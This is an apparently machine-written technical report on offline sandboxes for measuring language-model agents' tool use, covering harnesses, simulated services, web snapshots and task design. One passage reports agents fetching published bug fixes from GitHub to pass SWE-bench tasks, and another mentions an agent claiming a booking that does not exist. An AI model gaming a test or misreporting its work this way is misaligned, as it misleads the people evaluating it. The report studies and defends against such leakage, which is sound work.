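# Offline sandboxes for measuring how language-model agents use tools

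## How a tool-using model produces a score

An offline sandbox is a closed computing environment in which researchers run a language model on tasks with a fixed set of tools. They can reset it to the same starting state after every attempt. They use it to measure how well the model uses tools, that is, whether it looks in the right place and whether it then gets the answer right. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Leaderboards list that percentage beside the model's name, but it also depends on many other factors, which the sandbox is meant to keep constant.

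A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or query a database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the usual workaround. The model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation as text for the model to read. An agent is a model in this kind of loop, which can call tools and read their results before it answers.

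### One invoice, call by call

In an invented example task, a small firm has to decide whether to pass invoice 1047 to a debt collector. The task text gives the date, 30 June, and a rule: escalate an invoice if it is more than 30 days overdue, more than 500 euros remain unpaid, and the customer has no open dispute about it; otherwise, hold it. The answer must be one word, "escalate" or "hold". The agent has three tools, `read_invoice`, `read_payments` and `read_disputes`, each of which fetches one stored record.

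The software around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the task. The model's first reply is text requesting `read_invoice` with the argument 1047. The software parses this text by picking out the tool name and the argument and checking their form. It then runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation: customer C-22, 2,400 euros, due 12 May. The invoice is 49 days overdue.

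The model runs again on the longer text and requests `read_payments` for the same invoice. The record shows one payment of 1,000 euros, which leaves 1,400 unpaid. The model then requests `read_disputes` for customer C-22, a number it could only have taken from the first record. The result lists an unsettled dispute about invoice 1047, which the customer opened on 3 June. An agent that skipped this check would answer "escalate". The model's fourth reply contains no request, just the word "hold", so the software stops the loop. A grader, here a few lines of code, compares the word with the correct answer on file and records a pass.

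In Anthropic's version of the loop, the software continues only while the model's replies end in a tool request, so a refusal or a reply that hits its length limit also ends the loop. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a study of agents on scientific tasks, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a "finish" tool for submitting its answer and stopped the loop when the agent called it or time ran out. An attempt can therefore end without an answer, and the test's designer must decide how to count that.

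### Names for the parts

The invoice task took four steps. A step is one model call together with any tool calls it makes and the results that come back, so the final answer counts as a step even without a tool call. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running many benchmarks under one set of conditions, also counts complete passes through the loop. Anthropic calls such a pass a "turn" in the documentation for its agent software. One step can include several tool calls, because many models can put several requests into one reply. If the model had asked for the invoice and the payments together, the task would have taken three steps instead of four, with the same three lookups.

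An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the end of the run. Other writers call it a trial or a rollout, and *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent runs, lists those two words as synonyms.

The harness is the software around the model. It consists of the system prompt (the general instructions), tool definitions, parser, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. People in the field define the word differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and formats that the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. This report uses the broad sense, but excludes the separate system that assigns and grades tasks, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an "evaluation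 harness".

The environment is the files, databases, web pages or simulated services that the tools read and change. In the invoice example, it is the three records. *UniACE* describes how the environment changes as E(t+1) = δ(E(t), a(t)), where E(t) is its state at step t, a(t) is the agent's action and δ is the function that gives the next state. Reading a record doesn't change the state, but a fourth tool that set the invoice's status to "escalated" would. The grader could then check the database instead of relying on the agent's final message. This matters because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, as in Anthropic's example.

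A budget limits the steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money that an episode can use. With a budget of three steps, the invoice agent would have found the dispute, but the harness would have stopped it before it could answer. The grader would then have recorded the same failure as for an agent that never looked for the dispute.

Budgets are one way to control test-time compute, the computation used for answering rather than training. A researcher can increase test-time compute by letting the model write out longer reasoning before each request, by allowing more steps for rereading and checking, or by running several episodes and keeping one answer. Wiedmann and colleagues, for instance, gave reasoning three settings: none, reasoning that the harness discards after each step, and reasoning that stays in view for later steps. If each independent attempt succeeds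 with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that solves a task half the time thus has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, though a person or program must still identify the successful attempt.

Put one model together with one harness, tool list, format, budget and environment, and the result is a configuration. A score describes a configuration.

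### The score and its arguments

In symbols, the score is a function of everything that the researcher could have set differently:

s(model, tools, format, budget, environment, tasks)

The expected score on a set of N tasks is s = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N, where pᵢ is the probability that an episode on task i ends in a pass. Each probability depends on the model, tools, format, budget and environment. "Format" here means the prompt, the way the model must write its tool calls, and the rest of the harness. The grader is counted as part of the tasks. A published percentage is an estimate of s, since the same configuration can pass a task on one day and fail it on the next.

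The invoice result can easily be reversed without changing the model. If the researcher removes `read_disputes`, the agent cannot learn of the dispute. A strict parser might reject a request over a stray comma that a lenient one would accept. If a clerk closes the dispute overnight, the environment changes, and so does the right answer. On an easier invoice with no dispute, the hasty agent also passes.

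Suppose one laboratory publishes a score of 40% for model A with the three record tools, and another publishes 60% for model B with the same tools plus a search tool. At least three explanations fit these invented numbers. Only the first and last columns of the table are public.

| What produced the gain | Model A, no search | Model B, no search | Model A, search | Model B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
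| The model alone | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| The search tool alone | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the two together | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The two published numbers cannot distinguish the rows without the tests in the middle columns, which nobody has run. The last row is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In this case, search adds nothing to model A's score but adds 20 points to model B's. Only two arguments differ here. If all six could take two values each, there would be 64 combinations, of which the laboratories have measured two. Real comparisons between papers often look like this, so splitting a reported gain into parts takes new runs. For the same reason, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) calls for reports to state at least the model version, the harness, the tool privileges, the retry and timeout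 policy and the execution environment.

Even when the other five arguments are held fixed and only the model changes, the score may not measure how well the model uses tools. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write the score as S(m, c, j), for model, harness and grader, and ask which decisions the harness leaves to the model. If an invoice harness fetches all three records itself and pastes them into the prompt, any model that can apply a three-part rule will pass, and the score carries no information about choosing tools. They therefore require that the model make the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. If it doesn't, the researcher can hand those decisions back to the model or describe the score as a measurement of the whole system. A grader that checks the answer's appearance instead of its correctness also spoils the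 comparison, even when the model makes every decision itself.

### What "offline" covers

Offline means that the agent can reach only the model and the sandbox. The model may run in a distant data centre, in which case the harness sends each prompt over the internet to the company that serves the model. The tool calls run in a container, a sealed-off set of files and processes, with no network connection. Inspect, the open-source testing software built by Britain's AI Security Institute, has a similar design. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the program stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

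*Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, a typical offline benchmark from November 2026, disables networking, installs every software package in advance and offers the same six tools on every task. The paper explains that models with internet access could look up published solutions, where they exist, instead of solving the problems. Tasks that need the web can run offline on snapshots, which are stored copies of web pages.

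The institute's manual, *Sandboxing*, warns that blocking a container's network access affects only the processes inside it. The evaluation program and the model's provider can still use the network. Some providers also run tools on their own servers, as Anthropic does with web search. If a researcher leaves such a tool on, the test is live even when the container has no network access.

### From single calls to simulated worlds

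Early tests of tool use had no loop. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a single API call, a request in the exact form that another program accepts, and checked the call's structure against a reference collection rather than running it. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) turned to live services and collected 16,464 APIs from an online marketplace. Live services change and disappear, and when *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) went back to that collection, only 44.4% of its calls succeeded. It therefore uses a server that replays stored responses and has a language model imitate the service when neither a stored nor a real response is available. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) added state that persists between calls. For example, a text message fails while the simulated phone has no cellular service, and the agent must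 work out that it should switch the service on. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers much of this range in one benchmark, from single function calls to tasks of many steps. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* presents a simulated world that agents can change as well as read, with failures that the designers control. These stages overlapped, and *LiveMCPBench* (2025) returned to real-world tools, which it connects through a common standard called MCP.

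### What fixing the conditions is for

Researchers fix the tools, the format and the number of steps in the hope of isolating how well each model uses the same tools. They can also change only the tools or only the number of steps, to test whether an extra tool or a longer run helps. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, compare the method to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that only the wing section differs. The tunnel is not meant to reproduce real flight. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same design to the harness. It keeps the loop, the system prompt, the available tools and the sandbox files constant, and changes how the harness describes the tools and reports badly formed calls.

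Researchers disagree about whether every comparison between models should use the same harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues think it should. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept a common harness as one valid design, but they point out that any harness contains choices that suit some models better than others, so the resulting ranking holds only under that harness. They ask researchers to disclose the harness rather than requiring everyone to use the same one, and they also accept a grid that varies both the harness and the model. Wiedmann and colleagues built such a grid because changing one setting at a time cannot reveal how settings interact. They ran each of 432 combinations of five settings five times on every task.

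Anthropic trained Claude on the exact signatures of a handful of common tools, and reports in its guide that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A sandbox that adopts those signatures therefore favours Claude, while one that invents its own removes an advantage that Claude's users would have in practice. There may be no neutral format, in which case a researcher has to name the one chosen and try at least one other before claiming that a ranking reflects the models rather than the format.

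## Building an environment that stays the same between runs

An agent can change the environment for later runs by editing a record that the next agent will read. Outside events can also change it, such as when a clerk closes a dispute, a website moves a page, or a company releases a new version of its software. Either kind of change can turn a pass into a failure even if the model and harness stay the same. Most of the precautions are ordinary software engineering, but it is harder to decide what should replace a service that exists only on the internet.

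### A stored start and a clean copy

Researchers first save the state from which every run must start. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes the company's test system for business agents, gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. Before the run, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. After a successful run, the request is on the booking and the ticket is solved. If those changes stayed in the database, the next agent could do nothing and the database would still contain the records that the test requires.

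ThinkingBox prevents this by starting new server processes from the same records for every attempt. It shuts them down afterwards, even if the attempt crashes. Each attempt also has its own session, so several attempts at one task can run side by side without changing each other's bookings.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, achieves the same separation inside one database program. Each run has its own set of tables, filled from a fixed template. Any two runs r₁ and r₂ of an agent on a task must have the same initial state S₀, a requirement the paper writes as S₀(r₁) = S₀(r₂).

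What counts as a clean copy depends on the resource. Zhu and colleagues' UniACE framework copies files and databases for each task but starts local servers afresh. One of its card games runs on such a server, and the software stops any server that an earlier task left running. In the web-browsing tasks, leftover state could cause programming errors such as "list index out of range", which would count as failures by the agent.

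The answers need to be stored outside the agent's copy of the files. In the offline science benchmark from *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, the software copies only files marked as public into the sandbox. The answer files stay on the host machine, where the grader reads them after the episode ends. Checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file changes, confirm that every laboratory is using the same data.

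### Local tools, pinned versions, fixed dates

A tool that seems to run locally can still need the internet. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran three coding harnesses offline on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. One harness, OpenCode, downloads a search program the first time an agent uses its search tools. Without internet access, both the download and the searches fail, which could make a model look bad at navigating code. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. They also had to drop eight tasks because the tests that grade them call a public web service.

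Pinning means recording the exact version of each piece of software and installing that version every time. Without it, two models tested a month apart may have used different tools. Popular coding harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to work cited by Liu and Han. Liu and Han logged the version used in every scored attempt, but most of their runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, are still spread over releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.273. Their agents could install packages from a local mirror, which also needs freezing, or the same install command will fetch different code next month. A model that a company serves online is harder to pin. Guo and colleagues warn that GPT-4 Turbo, which their benchmark StableToolBench relies on, may change even under the same version number.

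The environment has to supply a fixed date, which is easy to overlook, and its stored pages have to come from about that time. In the invoice example, the task text gave the date as 30 June. If the agent used the computer's clock instead, the correct action for an undisputed copy of that invoice would change from "hold" on 11 June to "escalate" on 12 June, when it becomes 31 days overdue. Published benchmarks have the same problem. One question in the web-search part of the Berkeley leaderboard, BFCL, asks for the "current headmaster" of a school without saying what date "current" refers to.

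Some environments include chance on purpose. *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark with over 300 tools, generates varied starting states and occasional tool failures from random seeds. A seed is the starting value of a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Without a shared seed, one model might get three failed calls and another none. The seed controls only the environment, so the model's replies can still vary from run to run.

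### Closing the network

Liu and Han discovered by accident that agents with network access can fetch the solution to a task. In their early runs, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models could reach the web. Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug that a public software project has since fixed, and the fix is on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent fetched the fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), and in 152 of these it cited the number of the bug report or code change that the task came from. In all but two of the 312 trials, the agent went on to edit a file.

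Trials that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for trials that never used the network. The 25-point gap is only a rough estimate of the leak's effect, because the agents chose when to look for the fix and may have done so on different tasks. The leak clearly affected some models more than others. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials, so a ranking from these runs would have compared models that mostly looked up the answer with models that almost never did.

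Liu and Han discarded the results and moved the ban from the prompt to the network, where it applies even if the model ignores an instruction to stay off the web. Their allowlist lets the container reach only the model and the host machine during the episode. For Claude Opus, a proxy allows only calls to the model while the agent works, then lifts that restriction for the grading tests. They also switched off Claude Code's web search. Pysklo and colleagues redirect traffic instead of dropping it, so a program that the agent writes for the messaging service Slack reaches a local replica of Slack.

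Liu and Han were able to find the leak because the logs contained the arguments of every tool call. They searched the logs for signs of a lookup, such as a GitHub search result or a downloaded code change. Final scores alone would have shown only that some models were doing well. Full logs also help researchers answer questions they hadn't thought of beforehand. Zhu and colleagues keep the tool calls, final state and error messages of each run so that they can later assess its safety, for instance, without repeating it.

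### A programmed simulation: AppWorld

With the network closed, a task that involves a shop, a mailbox or the web needs a substitute for the real service. For the invoice agent's `read_payments`, a programmer could write a small payments database, record what the real system returned and play it back, or have a language model make up a plausible payment record on request.

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, is a programmed simulation of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. *ProST* (2025), which uses AppWorld to test small models, reports that it has 457 APIs that work on 101 database tables, with 370,000 rows about some 100 invented people. *Position* (2026) notes that these people have relatives and roommates, so a task can involve several of them. The agent writes Python programs that call the APIs, often feeding the result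 of one call into the next. A payment to a roommate changes the tables but moves no real money. The average task involves 1.8 apps and between nine and ten APIs.

Such a simulation stores what the agent writes so that the agent can read it back later, and the same request in the same state gives the same result. AppWorld's programmers checked their code with 1,780 automatic tests, which cover 98% of it. Those tests can show that the simulated shop works as its programmers intended, but not that it works like Amazon. *ProST* describes the apps as "abstract versions", and an agent that tries a real-app feature missing from the simulation will get an error.

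Pysklo and colleagues put this limit into a formula. They treat a service as a function f that takes a request r and a state S and returns a new state and a reply. Their replica f̂ has to satisfy

f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every state S and every request r in R*

where R* contains only the requests that the benchmark's tasks use. They built replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear, and checked them against the real services. Full equivalence, they write, is neither achievable nor necessary. That seems right for the routes the designers foresaw. An agent that finds another route may leave R*, and then it can fail on the replica with a method that would have worked on the real service.

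The other limit is labour, because people have to write and check every function. AppWorld has 457 APIs, which is many for a hand-built world, but *ToolLLM* collected about 36 times as many from live services.

### Stored pages: BrowseComp-Plus

Nobody can program a simulation of the web, so researchers store part of it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but not the pages that support them, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. The model failed on 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers could not download at least one of the pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking whether the remaining pages were enough to answer each question,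 and searched for more where they were not. After these checks, 830 questions remained.

A collection containing only supporting pages would make searching too easy. The researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, sent these to Google and stored the results as distractors. The collection has 100,195 documents. To check that the collection contains the answers, they gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. When the same model had to find pages itself using BM25, a classic method that matches words, it answered 14.6% correctly.

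With the pages fixed, researchers could vary the search engine alone. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares texts by meaning, and it needed slightly fewer searches with the latter. The search engine is therefore part of the environment, and a researcher who freezes the pages has to freeze it too.

The snapshot leaves out about a third of the original questions because o3, the download software or the students could not assemble the evidence for them, so the remaining questions are not a random sample. Zhu and colleagues later tried to restore the missing questions by sending agents based on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to find new pages, which limits the added evidence to what those two models could find. The search tool in the main experiments also returns only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, this cuts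 off the answer in every document that contains it. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Size is a more serious worry, since every document is in the collection because of one of the questions. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding general web pages, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. The paper calls this roughly ten times the original size, but it is nearly 98 times. They conclude that the ranking of the search methods does not change, and it doesn't. The distance between the methods does:

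| Model | Search method | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Search-R1-32B | BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1-32B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 8.3% |

For Qwen3-32B, the advantage of the better search method shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.7. Both models are weak searchers that make fewer than two searches per question, so the test doesn't show what would happen to GPT-5. A later version of the benchmark, which *CORE* (2026) uses, moves the questions to an independently built web collection of 553 million documents. It keeps only questions for which the new collection supports every step of the reasoning. This removes the suspicion that the collection was built around the documents needed to answer the questions, but it also means the questions have been filtered again.

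### A model that imitates the service: StableToolBench

A search engine can run any query over stored pages, but a stored API response can only answer a call with the same arguments. When StableToolBench's server has no exact match stored, it tries the real service and then a model that imitates the service. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4 Turbo as the imitating model and give it the service's documentation and up to five stored examples. The server stores the response it gets from either source.

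As designed, StableToolBench is not offline, and it changes with use. A researcher can freeze the store and cut off the real services, but the imitating model then has to generate every missing response. The number of missing responses depends on the agent under test. The server found about 97% of responses in the store for agents whose earlier calls were already there, but only 76% to 78% for newer models using one of two search strategies. The environment is therefore least fixed for new models, which are usually the ones people want to test.

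The imitated responses look realistic. Three people compared 70 real responses with imitated ones and could not reliably tell them apart. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, scores stayed about the same because the imitating model supplied the missing responses. Changing that model's version or randomness setting moved the score of one GPT-4 Turbo agent between 73.2% and 77.3%. Guo and colleagues consider this variation acceptable, but a four-point shift is as large as many of the differences that papers report between models.

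Language models can be poor at imitating error messages. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade imitated responses from 1 to 10 on how well they followed the documentation and the request. GPT-4o's own responses scored 5.93 for calls that had succeeded on the real service, but only 2.06 for calls that had failed. A likely reason is that the model writes a plausible result where the real service would have reported a missing argument. An agent's careless calls would then appear to succeed. The researchers then trained a small open model on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses, including some 10,000 failures, and it scored above 8 on failed calls. Because anyone can download the model and keep a copy, using it also avoids the problem of a provider silently changing the model.

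Even a trained imitation does not keep track of what earlier calls changed. In the paper's notation, the simulated response depends only on the request and the documentation, S = LLM(R, Doc), where S now stands for the response. Unlike the formula for Agent-Diff's replicas, this one has no term for the state of the service. If an agent creates a calendar entry and then asks for the day's entries, nothing ensures that the new one appears. Imitation therefore suits services that only look things up, and even there an invented temperature may be plausible but wrong. Researchers still use the method because it covers thousands of services at little cost. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for agents, used StableToolBench in May 2026, but only for tasks that the server was known to support.

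### The same tasks, live and from snapshots

Zhu and colleagues could test how much difference a snapshot makes because UniACE stores every benchmark as a triplet, D = ⟨I, T, E⟩. I is the set of instructions, each with a correct answer that the agent never sees. T is the set of tools, written as Python functions, and E is the environment. The researchers can replace E, and the tools' connection to it, without changing the instructions or the harness. They did this for two benchmarks that rely on search, BFCL Web Search and the research part of MultiAgentBench. In the latter, a team of agents reads scientific papers and proposes a new idea.

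| Benchmark | Model | Live | Snapshot | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 34.5 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 37.7 |

All four scores are higher offline, but by different amounts, so the choice of environment also changes the gaps between models. Offline, Gemini's lead over Qwen on BFCL falls from 46.5 points to 19.5, while GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama on MultiAgentBench grows from 4.3 points to 35.

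The logs of the live runs point to three causes. Some reference pages had disappeared or changed. Some sites blocked automated visitors and returned an error or an empty page. Many pages were full of menus, advertisements and cookie notices, which used up the agent's token budget. The question about the headmaster shows the effect of blocking. Offline, the agent read two pages from the school's website, one naming the current head and one announcing his successor, and answered correctly. In the live run, the site blocked every request, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to confirm the right name from other sources.

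Token counts support the third cause for some models. Qwen took 4.3 steps per task in both settings but read 126,900 tokens live and 16,900 offline. GPT-4o-mini, which gained the most, read slightly more offline than live, so its gain must come from something other than shorter pages.

Even so, Zhu and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the web's instability, because the snapshot differs from the web in other ways too. To build the snapshot for BFCL, they downloaded the pages that the benchmark lists as its sources, added further search results and some irrelevant text, and had a language model summarise the contents. The offline agent therefore searches a small collection of summaries built to contain the answer, while the live agent has to find it on the open web.

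One of their examples shows how much this can help. The question asks for the richest person, according to Forbes in April 2025, from the country that produces the most expensive tea. The reference answer is Zhang Yiming, co-founder of ByteDance. In the live run, the agent repeated the name of another Chinese billionaire from a search result. In the offline run, it found a 176-character record about Zhang and answered correctly. But according to the record, he "moved up to second place on a wealth ranking", which doesn't prove that he was the richest. The agent may have been right because it found no other candidate in the snapshot.

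Another question depends on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The live search gave his birthplace, Endicott, but the benchmark's author meant Rochester, and the offline agent used Rochester. In such cases, the snapshot removes an ambiguity in the question as well as the instability of the web.

To separate these effects, a researcher could first record the raw pages and search results available on one day and run agents on the recording, which would remove only the instability. Replacing the raw pages with summaries, and then the whole recording with the hand-picked collection, would show what each change adds.

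### Answers the model already knows

Closing the network stops an agent from looking up an answer, but the model may have learned the answer in training. The fixes that Liu and Han's agents downloaded are public, so a model trained on them could reproduce one inside a sealed container. The log would show the agent opening the right file and writing the right lines. Liu and Han report how often agents downloaded the fixes but don't claim that any company trained on them. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about HotpotQA, an older set of questions based on Wikipedia, which language models have been trained on extensively. The concern applies to any snapshot of real pages, including their own.

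Invented records, such as the dispute over invoice 1047 or AppWorld's 100 people, offer better protection because no model could have been trained on them before they were created. The protection weakens once the designers publish their tasks, because later models may train on them.

Memory can also lower a score. A model trained after the school's new headmaster took over might name him without searching, and the grader would mark it wrong because the reference answer dates from the snapshot.

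A partial check for question-answering tasks is to ask the same questions without the search tool. If the model answers a question correctly without searching, a correct answer with the tool does not show that the tool helped. This check does not work for bug fixing, because the agent needs its tools to open the files.

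## Tasks with a known difficulty and a checkable result

A score of 60% is hard to interpret unless the researcher knows how hard the tasks were and how often the grader was right, even in an environment that never changes. Researchers can set the difficulty when they build a task, or estimate it later from how long people take or how often models pass. They can grade the agent's tool calls, its final message or the records it leaves behind. These choices can change the gap between two models' scores, and sometimes which tasks count as hard.

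### Setting the difficulty in advance

The invoice task takes at least two calls. An open dispute is enough to hold an invoice, so an agent can read invoice 1047 for the customer number, read that customer's disputes and answer "hold" without looking at the payments. The depth of dependence, meaning the longest chain of calls in which each needs the result of the one before, is also two. An undisputed copy of the invoice takes three calls, because the agent has to check every condition before escalating. The depth is still two, since the payments lookup needs only the invoice number, which is in the task text.

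Now suppose the firm files disputes under the number of the customer's parent company, which appears only in a separate customer record. The agent has to read that record before it can search the disputes. This one change adds a call, a level of dependence between calls and another piece of evidence to find. If scores fell, the designer could not tell which of the three caused the drop.

Other changes are easier to separate. Adding forty disputes from other customers, or ten tools that the task doesn't need, introduces distractors without changing the shortest route. A timeout on the first call to `read_disputes` adds a call but no depth. In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues nest the obstacles. For example, the agent needs cellular service to send a text message, but it can't turn that on until it turns off low-battery mode.

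Task generators make such changes systematically by building tasks from a graph of tool calls. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) links invented functions in a hidden graph, where some functions need the output of others. The model has to find the calls that produce a target value. The researchers set the graph's size, its depth and the number of distractor functions. Scores fell sharply as depth increased. Strong models often wrote valid calls but filled them with wrong or outdated values from earlier steps. To address this, the researchers restated the earlier values at each step.

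*StateForge* (2026) applies the idea to tools that change records. A link in its graph can also mean that one call establishes a condition for another, as when an agent reads an order's status to see whether it can cancel the order. The generator has separate controls for the length of the chain, the density of distractors, the eligibility rules and the evidence required. Its tasks average 69 calls, and each includes at least one change to the stored records that a grader can check.

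For Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues drew the intended number of calls at random, favouring short tasks, and had language models write a task for each draw. The 224 finished tasks need between 1 and 24 calls, and 5.3 on average. In 147 of them, the prompt leaves out an identifier that the agent must look up. Hiding an identifier usually adds a search, so even here, tasks with more missing information tend to need more calls.

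### ZebraArena: queries required and queries made

*ZEBRAARENA* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) controls exactly how much information a task withholds. Its tasks are logic puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has one value for each attribute, such as owner, colour or pet, and no two houses share a value. N houses and M attributes allow (N!)^M arrangements, or 216 for three houses and three attributes, and the full set of clues rules out all but one.

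The researchers then remove up to half of the clues, so that several arrangements fit those that remain. The agent can ask yes-or-no questions about a single fact (does Eric live in house 2?) or about a relation (does Eric live next to the cat's owner?). A program answers from the solution, so the answers are always correct. Knowledge of the real world doesn't help the agent.

The number of withheld clues, K*, serves as the minimum number of queries. The inefficiency ratio is T/K*, where T is the number of queries the agent makes. A solver also counts how many arrangements still fit after each answer, which shows whether a query ruled anything out. On the largest puzzles, with six clues withheld, the seven models behaved very differently:

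| Model | Queries per puzzle | Queries that ruled something out | Puzzles with fewer than six valid queries | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 82% | 0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5 | 78% | 8.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.7 | 39% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 71% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.0 | 39% | 49.6% | 16.5% |
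| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.2 | 53% | 16.5% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama made almost the same number of queries but failed in different ways. The percentages imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro made too few queries on 45 of the 121 puzzles and solved none of those. On the other 76 it solved 26. Nearly half of its failures therefore began with too little information. Llama made at least six valid queries on 101 puzzles and still solved none, so most of its trouble lay in choosing useful questions or combining the answers. A bare accuracy score would not separate these cases. (The paper's abstract gives 60% accuracy on hard puzzles for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which doesn't match its own detailed results for GPT-5.)

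However, an agent may need luck to match K*. If a missing clue leaves four possible arrangements, one yes-or-no question settles the puzzle only if the agent happens to ask about the right one. On medium puzzles with one missing clue, GPT-5-mini averaged 2.1 queries, about twice K*, although 97% of its queries ruled something out. An agent can therefore have an inefficiency ratio of two while wasting almost no queries, so it is safer to compare models with each other than with K*.

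Zhao and colleagues also told agents that they had only K* queries, without enforcing the limit. On medium puzzles with four missing clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 12.1%. A budget of twelve queries brought it back to 67.6%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed at 94.9% on puzzles with two missing clues, but the model exceeded its limit of two queries, averaging 3.8.

### The same amount of work, arranged differently

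Withholding more clues makes an episode longer and less certain. Anand, Wang and Du (2026) keep the length fixed in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*. Each of their tasks has eight operations and a few registers, each storing a number from 0 to 7. To complete an operation, the agent must choose the slot whose code matches the current value of a particular register. Completing the operation adds a known amount to a register. In the main experiment, choosing a wrong slot or attempting an operation out of order ends the episode, so every success takes exactly eight calls.

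The researchers vary four things within those eight calls: the longest chain of prerequisites, the number of slots to choose from, the number of registers in use, and whether the feedback repeats the registers' current values. If it doesn't, the agent has to keep track of the values itself, which it can do from the starting numbers and the reported changes.

Even this design can't change depth alone, because changing depth also changes the number of valid orders. Eight independent operations can go in 8! = 40,320 orders, but a single chain of eight allows only one. The number also depends on the shape of the graph. At depth two, four separate pairs allow 2,520 orders, while two layers of four allow 576 because the whole first layer must come before the second. An agent that picks its order at random succeeds with probability 1/16 on the pairs and 1/70 on the layers, although the tasks have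 the same length and depth.

To test the design, Anand and colleagues wrote eight simple programs, most with a known weakness, and ran them on 49,152 tasks. The program without restrictions solved every task. The success rate of the program that chose its order at random fell from 100% at depth one to nearly zero at depth eight, and the other three changes made no difference. The success rate of a program that examined one slot before guessing fell from 100% with two slots to zero with eight. A program that remembered only two registers never failed when the feedback repeated the values, but it solved only about 1% of tasks with eight registers when the feedback did not.

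These results were predictable from the programs' code, so they are a good check that the tasks can distinguish one weakness from another. They also show that difficulty depends on the method an agent uses. A program that built an index of the codes beforehand solved every task it attempted, regardless of the number of slots.

Some tasks limit the success rate of any method. In one variant, the researchers redrew the registers at random after every operation and hid the new values. With N operations, b slots and values visible for v operations, the probability of completing the task is at most b^(−(N−v)). For eight operations, four slots and values visible only for the first operation, this limit is 4^(−7), or 1 in 16,384. A score near zero on such tasks would therefore provide no information about the agent.

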